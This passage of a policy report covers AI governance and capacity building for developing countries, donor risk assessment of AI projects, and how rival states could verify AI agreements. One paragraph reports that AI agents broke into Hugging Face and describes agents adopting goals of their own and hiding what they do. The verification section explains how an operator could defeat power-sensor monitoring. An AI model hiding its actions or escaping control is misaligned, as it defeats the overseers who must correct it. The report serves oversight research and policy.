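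None of this protects patients unless a regulator can refuse the system or withdraw it later. To do that, the regulator needs legal authority, a budget that does not depend on the supplier, and political support, especially when rejecting the software would also mean losing a donor's grant. By early 2025, the World Health Organization had judged only eight African medicines regulators to be stable and well-functioning, and AI was a new kind of product even for them.

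### AI for Development

AI for Development, or AI4D, has paid for parts of this capacity. The programme began in Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars over four years from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Sweden's aid agency. It supported university laboratories, policy research and work on African languages. In 2021, Kathleen Siminyu and colleagues reported that the language project had produced at least nine open datasets and a first set of models trained on them. Developers can use such datasets to improve their models, and evaluators can use them to build tests.

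Britain joined on a larger scale at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when it announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners, centred on AI4D. The partners aimed to create or expand at least eight AI laboratories at African universities and to help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI. AI4D has also supported the Global Index on Responsible AI, a project led from South Africa whose 2024 edition compared 138 countries.

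Nine datasets and an index are useful, but they don't show that any regulator has stopped or corrected a harmful system, which is the purpose of safety capacity. The funding is also small for the task. Even if the partners spent the whole £80 million on ten regulators and nothing on laboratories, each regulator would get a one-off £8 million.

### A scientific panel for every government

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 to give all its members a part in AI governance. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Each year it must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any one country, and serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them.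 Its co-chairs are Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

The panel wrote its preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. Its findings cover seven areas, including the science of AI, jobs, human rights and child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel attributes the AI divide to unequal influence over the technology's development as well as unequal access to it, and includes gaps in governance and public service skills in that divide. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

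On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release, says that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. A panel drawn from every region chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief, which suggests that wider participation need not push frontier risks off the agenda.

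Developing countries did not get quite the UN AI panel they wanted. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 of them in the negotiations, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they asked for more say over nominations and a loose link that would let governments guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

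The rich countries' position made the AI panel faster. Governments review the UN climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel published its brief about two months after the break-in. Its work so far does not support the common objection that UN bodies are too slow for AI. In exchange for speed, its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

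### The Global Dialogue and the American objection

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society compare policies and discuss cooperation. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. López and Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, chaired it.

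More than 1,500 written submissions arrived in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they are not a poll of public opinion, but they do show that a government asking for capacity building may not share the first priority of its own researchers and campaigners.

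The main product of the meeting was a non-binding summary by the two chairs. It records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and for helping developing countries shape AI as well as use it. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The United States opposes giving these bodies authority. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour. It argues that AI governance lies outside the UN's proper role and that central control would hold back innovation. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports the economic argument that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made in June. He said governments should focus on opportunity in AI instead of restriction, and he proposed "innovation sovereignty", the ability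 to contribute to future breakthroughs, as an alternative to building every layer of the technology at home. That month, 34 other countries signed an American statement on AI opportunity.

The United States still took part in Geneva, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States and many developing countries want much the same thing on adoption, but they disagree about whether countries without leading AI companies should help set the terms.

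This approach's weak commitments are harder to defend than its slowness. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. That is about 0.5 per cent of what the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI this year, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make anyone contribute. Supporters can answer that evaluators can be trained without a treaty, and that a few donors can start while the others talk. This is true, but it is also a reason to find those donors before organising another global meeting.

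### What China offers

China has made capacity building the centre of its AI diplomacy. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it stressed national sovereignty and the need to narrow technological gaps. The next year, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity building by consensus, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a China-based organisation. In September 2024, China followed the resolution with a capacity-building plan, promising ten training programmes by the end of 2025.

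China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American AI Action Plan. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan supports shared computing infrastructure, open-source models, common standards and safety testing, and backs both UN bodies, but like most such documents it sets no budget.

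Xi Jinping made more specific promises in Shanghai in July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi presented this help as a way to prevent a "new historical injustice". If spread evenly, the 1,000 training places a year would give each of the 134 countries in Oweke's bloc about seven. Seven good evaluators a year would help a small regulator a great deal, but attending a seminar is not enough to qualify someone as an evaluator.

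The most ambitious part of the offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in 2025. It will be based in Shanghai, with a council of members to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of the month. The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

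| Region | Signatories by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
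| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, and that WAICO was not yet fully operational. WAICO therefore has no track record to assess.

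### Training, markets and votes

Critics suspect that China is buying customers and political support. One of WAICO's three priorities is to match suppliers of AI with buyers, which gives this suspicion some basis. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. A participant at the Shanghai conference told Fortune (2026) that Xi was signalling China's reliability as a partner for developing countries, and that China would not let the United States monopolise AI.

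Recipient countries accept help from several sides. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in June and signed up to WAICO in July. Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the Western-led network that tests AI models. Brazil and Indonesia, two of the markets where IFP wants Washington to promote American AI, are also WAICO members. None of these countries has treated accepting China's offer as a commitment to avoid American suppliers, although their freedom to choose may shrink once a ministry depends on one supplier's system.

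China's offer also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that some observers doubt the companies can afford to, because frontier models are expensive to train. A country that has already downloaded a model could keep using it, but its engineers might have to pay for the next one.

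Training can be useful even when the donor has commercial motives, which American export promotion also has. The more important question is whether the help would allow a regulator to reject the donor's own product. Unlike a seminar on one company's software, a set of local test cases that the ministry owns would allow this, because its staff could run the same 3,000 cases on a Chinese model and an American one and buy neither if both recommended the wrong dose for children.

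## The case for assessing every assisted project before funding it

A health ministry with its own test cases can turn down a bad AI assistant. Many ministries don't have test cases yet, which leaves the funder as the only other party able to reject one. UN human rights officials and many development researchers therefore want donors and development banks to assess each AI project before committing money to it, and to keep checking afterwards.

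### Why a funder shares responsibility

If the clinics' assistant recommends a wrong dose and a nurse acts on it, the funder's share of the blame is harder to determine than that of the nurse, the supplier that built the assistant or the ministry that chose it. The UN human rights office's draft *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023) addresses this kind of question for UN bodies. Under the draft, an organisation may cause a harm by its own acts, contribute to it alongside others, or be linked to it only through a partner. A UN body that gives biometric equipment to a police force has contributed to persecution if the police use it to track human rights defenders. The UN body should then stop supplying the equipment, press the police to stop, and consider helping the victims obtain redress.

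A funder's responsibility for harm depends largely on what it could have foreseen. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The seller has contributed to the harm if a buyer with a record of unlawful union-busting uses the software to find and dismiss organisers. It has not contributed if a university obtains the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave the seller reason to expect misuse.

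By the same reasoning, a donor that pays for an assistant in a language in which nobody has tested it contributes to the wrong doses that follow. A donor that tested carefully and missed a rare fault is much less responsible, but its responsibility grows if it learns of the fault and keeps paying without acting.

The OECD wrote its guidance for companies and investors, so an aid agency can apply it only by analogy. The UN's B-Tech project on technology and human rights addresses governments directly. Its *Bridging Governance Gaps in the Age of Technology* says that states giving technology companies financial support should use the opportunity to ensure that those companies respect human rights. That principle would cover export credits as well as grants.

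The argument is weaker when aid is less closely tied to a particular project. A donor that contributes to a country's whole health budget can't reasonably answer for every piece of software the ministry buys. But this limit on the donor's responsibility creates a loophole, because a ministry could pay for its riskiest software from general funds and submit only the safe projects for assessment.

### Which rules still apply

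The United States produced two of the most detailed guides but no longer maintains either. An October 2023 executive order directed USAID and the State Department to publish a playbook that adapted NIST's AI risk framework to conditions abroad, according to a USAID request for comments. ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) reprints the playbook's summary, which recommends rigorous testing in development settings, public sharing of the results, and datasets that reflect local languages. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and USAID closed that July. *Organisational learning* (2026), a column from the German development institute IDOS, describes an AI learning project that USAID had to abandon.

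The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) was voluntary from the start, and the department has now archived it with a notice that the content is not updated. Other funders can still borrow from both documents, especially the profile, which contains good questions.

The UN's rules are older. A UN policy on support to outside security forces was already over a decade old by the time of IGF's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022), the record of an Internet Governance Forum meeting. In June 2023, UN leaders decided to extend due diligence beyond such support. The final guidance on technology, OHCHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2025), covers a system from conception to disposal. It is written for UN bodies, although UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence* notes that the guidance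 also informs partners, suppliers and member states about the UN's approach.

The World Bank has the strongest legal leverage. Under its Environmental and Social Framework, in use since 2018, Bank staff classify each investment project as high, substantial, moderate or low risk. The borrowing government then assesses the risks and signs a plan of commitments, which becomes part of the loan agreement. People who believe a project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. But none of the framework's ten standards is specifically about AI. A wrong dose could come under community health and safety, if somebody at the Bank or the ministry raises it. The framework also does not cover the Bank's policy loans, which support a government's budget in return for reforms.

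Among national donors, Switzerland has made AI guidance part of its routine funding decisions. The OECD's *Switzerland's efforts towards responsible use of AI in international co-operation* reports that the Swiss aid agency requires staff and partners to use its AI guide, the Working Aid, in project documents and internal financing requests. The guide's ten principles include human oversight, participation by affected communities, and avoiding dependence on foreign companies.

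Britain relies more on general rules. The *Programme Operating Framework* (2026) of the British foreign ministry (FCDO) governs all kinds of aid programmes and allows streamlined approval for projects under £250,000. The FCDO has also told potential suppliers that it has begun work on a responsible AI framework for humanitarian action.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Standing in December 2026 |
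|---|---|---|
| State Department profile | Any organisation | Voluntary, archived |
| USAID playbook | US agencies and their partners | Its lead agency has closed |
| UN technology guidance | UN bodies | Current guidance |
| World Bank framework | Governments that borrow for investment projects | Binding through the loan agreement, with no AI standard |
| Swiss Working Aid | Aid staff and partners | Required in funding requests |
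| UK operating framework | British aid programmes | Mandatory rules for all programmes |
| OECD guidance | Companies and investors | Voluntary |

### From proposal to contract

An assessment begins with a precise description of how the AI will be used. The State Department's profile calls for a purpose that is "well-specified and finite". "Suggesting a diagnosis and a dose to a nurse who is treating a child under five for fever, cough or diarrhoea" would qualify, and assessors could draw up test cases from it, whereas "improving primary care" would be too broad.

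The same description helps them work out who could be hurt. Children are the obvious group, but a supervisor may also blame a nurse for following the assistant's advice, or for ignoring it. A record may reveal a patient's HIV status to her employer. The workers who labelled the training images may already have suffered. The OECD gives the example of a cancer-detection system whose data came from people who labelled thousands of images, some of them graphic, without any mental health support.

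Assessors cannot investigate everything equally, so the OECD and OHCHR both rank harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how fully they can be repaired. Likelihood matters too. A fatal dose ranks above an unnecessary blood test even if unnecessary tests are much more common, though a funder should still count the tests. Nurses and parents should help with this ranking before the design is fixed, because they know things a head office does not, such as which clinics have one telephone for six staff.

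The assessors then ask what the clinics would use without the project. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) lists a simple chatbot, a human teacher and a paper process as possible comparisons. For the clinics, the comparison might be a printed treatment chart, a telephone line to a doctor, or a general chatbot that nurses already consult on their own phones. If half the nurses already ask a chatbot about doses, refusing to fund a tested assistant does not keep AI out of the clinics.

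Testing should involve the languages, equipment and patients that the assistant will be used with. The Center for Global Development's playbook divides testing into four levels: whether the AI performs as intended, whether people use the product, whether it changes what they know and do, and whether it improves lives. At the first level, developers should at least write 30 to 50 model cases, have experts review the answers, and set a pass mark for each measure, including at least one measure of safety. Setting the pass marks before testing prevents anyone from later deciding that a disappointing score is acceptable.

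Fifty cases are too few to show that a medical tool is safe, especially when they cover several languages. Suppose the clinics work in five languages and the testers write ten cases in each. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one case in ten in one of those languages, then

chance of a clean result in that language = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

The minimum is useful for rejecting bad tools early. A funder should ask for many more cases and separate results by language before it pays for thousands of consultations.

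The higher levels need real users, so nobody can complete them before any money is spent. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, warns that data on usage and technical performance cannot show whether people's health improves. A funder can pay a small sum for laboratory tests, more for a supervised pilot, and the full amount only if the pilot goes well.

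Assessors should next find out where the supplier stores the ministry's records, which of its employees can read them, whether it may train other models on them, and which country's courts can order it to hand them over. The inspector general of USAID, the former American aid agency, listed data breaches, misuse and failures that are difficult to detect among the risks of AI. The ministry also needs the right to take its records away in a usable format, or it may be unable to leave a supplier that has become careless.

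Assessors can most easily miss reuse by police or soldiers in projects that have nothing to do with security. The UK government's *OSJA Guidance* (2017) requires officials to assess human rights risks before they help foreign police, courts or armed forces, and FCDO's *Overseas Security and Justice Assistance Guidance* includes a checklist for capacity building. A grant for child health would not normally prompt such a review, but an interior ministry that can search the clinics' records may learn where a dissident's family lives. Assessors therefore need to check whether the law lets security agencies demand health records, whether the system connects to a national identity database, and what the government has done with such data before.

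Whatever they find should affect the contract. For the clinics, the funder could require that a nurse approve every dose, that the software be disabled in languages in which it has not passed testing, and that the supplier give notice before changing the model, since an update can make old test results worthless. The contract could also prohibit the use of records for policing and name an office where patients can seek redress, which the State Department's profile recommends. A funder has the most influence before it signs. The OECD notes that the means of pressure left afterwards include withholding updates, support or server access. In a clinic, any of these could hurt patients.

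Once the assistant is running, doctors should review a random sample of consultations, because nurses will report only the mistakes they notice. The agreement should also specify when the clinics would suspend the assistant. They might stop using it for one disease after two confirmed fatal errors, for example, and return to printed charts while engineers investigate. That works only if the clinics have kept the charts and the nurses remember how to use them. Under the OECD guidance, a supplier should meet a high standard before relaunching a system that has proved capable of harm, and should retire the system if it cannot be reliably repaired.

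The OECD treats ending the whole relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to repair the harm have failed or the harm is too severe to tolerate. It also asks companies to consider who would suffer if they left. A donor that leaves abruptly could deprive clinics of the vaccine records stored in the same system.

### Three decision rules and one invented case

Suppose the clinics hold 200,000 consultations a year, and nurses make an error in 10 per cent of them, or 20,000. The supplier has tested its assistant in the languages used in 160,000 of these consultations, where it cuts the error rate to 8.4 per cent. The other 40,000 are in a language the supplier never tested, and in a pilot the assistant raises the error rate there to 13 per cent. These figures are invented.

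tested languages: 160,000 × (10% − 8.4%) = 2,560 fewer errors

untested language: 40,000 × (13% − 10%) = 1,200 more errors

net result: 2,560 − 1,200 = 1,360 fewer errors

A funder that uses *expected net benefit* adds up the likely gains and losses and approves a project if the total is positive, as it is here. British aid officials use a broader value-for-money test that covers economy, efficiency, effectiveness, equity and cost-effectiveness, according to UK Parliament papers. Equity is a problem for the assistant because one language group bears all the additional errors.

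A *veto* forbids certain harms whatever the benefits. OHCHR's draft encourages UN bodies to discuss "red lines" for technologies whose risks are too great. If a funder's veto covers any foreseeable rise in medical errors for an identifiable group, the funder must reject the assistant as proposed. It could accept a version that is switched off in the untested language, which would still avoid all 2,560 errors and cause none of the extra 1,200.

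*Comparison with the likely alternative* also leads to the restricted version. The State Department's profile combines a net-benefit test with a rule that the AI system should be better suited to the task than options with fewer risks to human rights, including options without AI. The restricted version results in 1,200 fewer errors a year than the original proposal. A funder that checks only for a net benefit could therefore approve a project that is clearly worse than another available for the same money.

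So far the rules give different results only for the original proposal, but they differ further when a possible leak of patient records is considered. Suppose the clinics treat 100,000 patients, of whom 80,000 speak the tested languages, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the assistant's whole database leaks. The expected number of leaked records is then 2,000 a year for the full version and 1,600 for the restricted one, although in most years nothing leaks. There are two other options. Printed charts with some training would cut the error rate to 9 per cent in every language and store no records. A rival supplier offers the ministry an assistant that is equally accurate in every language, but with a 5 per cent chance of a leak.

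| Option | Errors a year | Expected leaked records a year |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 20,000 | 0 |
| Assistant in every language | 18,640 | 2,000 |
| Assistant in tested languages only | 17,440 | 1,600 |
| Printed charts and training | 18,000 | 0 |
| Rival's assistant in every language | 18,640 | 5,000 |

To apply the net-benefit rule, the funder has to decide how bad a leaked record is compared with a medical error. If they are equally bad, the full version fails, because 2,000 leaked records outweigh 1,360 avoided errors, while the restricted version passes by 960. If a leaked record is only half as bad as an error, both versions pass. No study can settle that ratio. It also varies between patients, since a leaked record of a sprained ankle is trivial, but a patient whose HIV diagnosis leaks may lose her job or her marriage.

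A funder that vetoes projects that expose patients to persecution might reject both versions if the records could reveal, for example, which men have male partners in a country that imprisons men for same-sex relationships. But the veto needs a probability threshold, because a rule against any possibility of a leak would forbid every electronic health record, including those the ministry already keeps.

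Under the comparison rule, the decision can depend on what the ministry would do after a refusal. If it would print charts, the restricted assistant would prevent only 560 more errors than the charts and cause 1,600 expected leaks, so many funders would prefer the charts. If it would accept the rival's offer, refusal would lead to 1,200 more errors and 3,400 more expected leaks than funding the restricted assistant, so the comparison rule favours funding it, even though the veto forbids this.

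The prospect of a worse supplier is a real consideration, but anyone who wants a contract can claim that a competitor is waiting, so a funder should ask for evidence, such as a written offer. Even then, the evidence would not justify every project. A UN body that equips a police force to hunt dissidents could not defend itself by showing that another vendor would have sold the same equipment.

The most defensible approach is to keep a short list of vetoes for grave abuses, then compare several designs instead of judging only the one in the application. Net benefit can help rank the designs that remain. In the invented case, the best design may not be in the table. The clinics could use the assistant in the tested languages and printed charts in the other, which would reduce errors to 17,040. The supplier could store records without names, so that a leak would reveal much less. The funder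 could also pay for test cases covering the fifth of consultations that the assistant does not yet serve, since those patients have an equal claim to better care.

### Delay, paternalism and box-ticking

Assessment takes time, and some patients will suffer in the meantime. If it delays the clinics' project by six months, 680 more errors occur than if the unassessed version had been in use. The restricted version then avoids 1,200 more errors a year than the unassessed one, so it makes up the loss in about seven months. But nobody knows before the assessment whether the assistant works equally well in all the languages. If it did, the same delay would allow 1,600 avoidable errors and provide only reassurance.

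Launching in every language and monitoring for problems, as critics may suggest, could take months to reveal a higher error rate. If doctors check 200 consultations a month in the untested language, they should expect 20 errors at the old rate and 26 at the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. After five months they would have checked 1,000 and could expect 130 errors instead of 100, which is much harder to attribute to chance. By then the assistant would have caused about 500 additional errors across all consultations. A better way to save time is to launch in the languages that have passed while testing continues in the others.

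Funders can also vary the depth of the assessment. The OECD accepts that low-risk uses may need no further investigation, and a tool that translates public health leaflets could be cleared in a day if a native speaker reads the translations. Grant size is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a project needs, because software is cheap to copy. A grant well under Britain's £250,000 threshold might put an AI assistant into every clinic in a small country. The Swiss agency's guide includes the principle "go slowly by design", but the agency also recognises that not engaging with AI carries risks.

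The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. A health minister may ask why officials in London or Bern should decide which risks her patients may take, particularly if hospitals in those cities use similar software with less scrutiny. A funder can reply that it is deciding only how to spend its own money and that the ministry remains free to buy the assistant without its help, though that freedom means little if the ministry can't afford to.

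Part of the remedy is to let the country's own doctors choose the test cases and set the acceptable error rate, and to leave the results with the ministry. A funder should also ask nothing of foreign clinics that it would not ask of clinics at home. But it cannot defer to the minister on everything. If the danger is police access to records, her government may be the source of it. She also may not represent all of the patients' interests, so the funder should consult patients as well as the ministry.

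The procedure is most likely to fail by becoming a box-ticking exercise. An official with a deadline can write "risk of bias: mitigated" without speaking to a nurse. The written standards also have gaps. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, lobbied for stronger OECD guidance. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the approach based on severity but criticizes the guidance for leaving out many of AI's human and environmental risks. Staffing is also thin. When the Swiss agency drew up its guide, most of its employees had little or no experience with AI. The network that now supports them has four people who spend part of their time on AI, plus a contact in each division.

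A funder can fix some of this without more staff. It can publish the pass mark before the test and the result afterwards, with patients' details removed, so that local doctors and journalists can challenge a doubtful approval. It can also publish how many AI projects it changed, postponed or refused each year. A low number may only mean that applicants improved their proposals because they expected a serious review. But if a funder has approved a hundred projects and changed none of them, its assessors should be able to show which questions they asked and which answers would have led them to refuse funding.

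## What rivals can share and verify

A funder can refuse to pay until a supplier opens its AI system to inspection, but rival governments have no such leverage over each other. Critics of AI diplomacy argue that any safety work Washington shares with Beijing will also make Chinese models more capable. They also argue that nobody can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI, so the honest party would lose. Neither is a strong objection to an incident channel, but joint research makes sense only if the first objection is wrong or exaggerated, and limits on training only if governments can check compliance.

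### What a rival could gain from safety work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) separates four dangers of cooperation that critics often treat as one. The first is that safety research can make everyone's models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind they prefer, which makes the model both safer and more useful. The second is that a rival that is behind gains more than its partner and narrows the gap. Cooperation can also expose secrets outside AI, since a joint study of how AI might attack power grids could require each side to describe the weak points of its own grid. Finally, a partner may use the work to do harm, perhaps by planting a back door in shared software.

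The table sets these dangers against four kinds of safety work that governments or researchers have proposed to share.

| Kind of work | Makes all models more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possible, about chips and data centres | Possible, through back doors |
| Protocols and good practice | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable | Only by bending standards to favour its own firms |
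| Shared software and computers | Possible, but probably by little | Possible, but partners could see it | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations of models | Only indirectly | Possible, through methods that draw out full ability | Yes, for subjects such as hacking | Possible, if partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier to cooperate on. Verification usually confirms what a party has already claimed. A method for checking how much computation a training run used, for instance, does not show anyone how to train a better model. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. The main worry is a back door that would let one side fake compliance. Developing the method in public and paying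 outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

Protocols are less risky to share than software or computers because they mostly contain what both sides already know. They could include a common definition of an AI incident, which the United States and China still lack. Shared software and computers speed up whatever research people use them for. Evaluations are risky to share when they include techniques for getting better performance from a model. Telling models to "think step by step", as the American testers did in the joint reading test of 2024, began as such a technique, and some developers have since built it into their products.

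The experts based these ratings on judgment and did not measure how much any shared method helped. The ratings also leave out the benefits of sharing, and protocols may be easy to share partly because they contain little that the other side lacks. The categories are also broad, and a test of whether a model gives safe answers in Kiswahili belongs to one of the harder areas, but a government could share it with far less risk than the security design of a chip, which belongs to one of the easier ones. Officials would do better to judge each item separately than to approve or forbid a whole category.

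They should also ask what the rival could learn without an official exchange. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, when they overtook British researchers. Most of what the AI institutes' network has learned about testing is also public. An official exchange can help China catch up only by providing information that these sources don't.

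### Nuclear locks and nuclear tests

Supporters of sharing often point to the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough for Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

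The precedent shows that a government can make a rival's most dangerous technology safer and benefit from doing so. But unlike a nuclear lock, which does not make a warhead more powerful, a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably also makes it a better programmer or hacker. A general may leave an agent unused for fear that it will exceed its orders, and a good safety method would remove that fear. The closest AI equivalents of the nuclear lock are protections that do not change a model's abilities, such as standards for guarding model weights against theft.

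The other common precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. It helped the two countries make progress on arms control. The comparison with AI fails because a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run only draws power and gives off heat, as any other large computing job does. A missed violation also matters more with AI, because one forbidden training run produces a file of weights that the violator can copy and use for years.

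Before sharing safety material, a government could run an experiment to test the objection that the material would also make agents more capable. Officials could give 20 teams of engineers the same open-weight model and computing budget, then give the safety material to ten teams chosen at random. If those ten produced clearly more capable agents, the critics would be right about that material. If the two groups' agents were about equally capable, the critics' case would be much weaker, although 20 teams would be too few to rule out a small effect. The most likely result is a trade-off, such as far fewer escapes and slightly faster work, and officials would at least have an estimate of both effects. The experiment would not detect secrets in the material, so security staff would still have to review it.

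### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to work out how states could check one another's large AI projects. If a company says its data centre only answers users' questions with an approved model, a verifier has to confirm that the model is the approved one and that it produced the answers. The verifier must also confirm that the same chips are not training another model at night, and that neither the company nor its government has a hidden second data centre.

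Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. The time estimates in the table come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), and each is for the mechanism in that paper closest to the layer. The estimates cover design and installation. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates.

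| Layer | What it observes | How it can fail | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A protected record of what each chip ran | The owner extracts a secret key, or a supplier has planted a back door | 1–4 years |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The tap misses a link, or leaks the operator's secrets | 2–5 years |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The operator disguises training as permitted work | 1–3 years, plus a trusted data centre |
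| Whistleblowers | What employees have seen | Few people know, or all of them stay loyal | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees lie well | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Spies' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images | Other states cannot check the evidence | Under 1 year |

Sensors alone would rarely be enough, because they measure how hard chips are working but not what they compute. Baker and colleagues would combine them with *re-running*. The operator keeps a detailed record of each job, and the verifier repeats small, randomly chosen parts of the job to check whether the results match. If the declared jobs account for all the computing the sensors detect, the operator has no capacity left for a secret one. But the records may include model weights, so the verifier has to repeat the work in a data centre that both governments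 trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building one would take one to six years.

Several layers are valuable because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three independent layers would each miss a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the layers share weaknesses. Taps and sensors may both depend on the same trusted data centre, and all the methods that rely on employees fail if hardly anyone knows about the project. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. Then

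chance of at least one report with 200 people = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

chance of at least one report with 20 people = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

As AI agents do more of the research, a secret project may also need fewer people than it would have in 2025. The methods that governments could introduce fastest are therefore becoming less reliable.

Scher and Thiergart stress that access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips in declared data centres within a year, and joint monitoring of the exits could follow within two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists physical inspection as usable now, and meters inside chips and hardware off-switches as still needing research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for declared data centres within a few years if they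 made a serious effort. The fastest route therefore requires the most trust, because Washington and Beijing would have to let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

### Prototypes and simulations in 2026

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas, mostly on a very small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip answered queries or stood idle. Software learned from these recordings to flag anything different. Although the recordings included no examples of training, the software caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson had hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

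The original recording is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of training that shared the chip with permitted work. It still detected training that ran alone, so a routine check would have missed the problem. Inspectors could prevent this by reading the code while the recording runs, but the operator would have to let them see the code.

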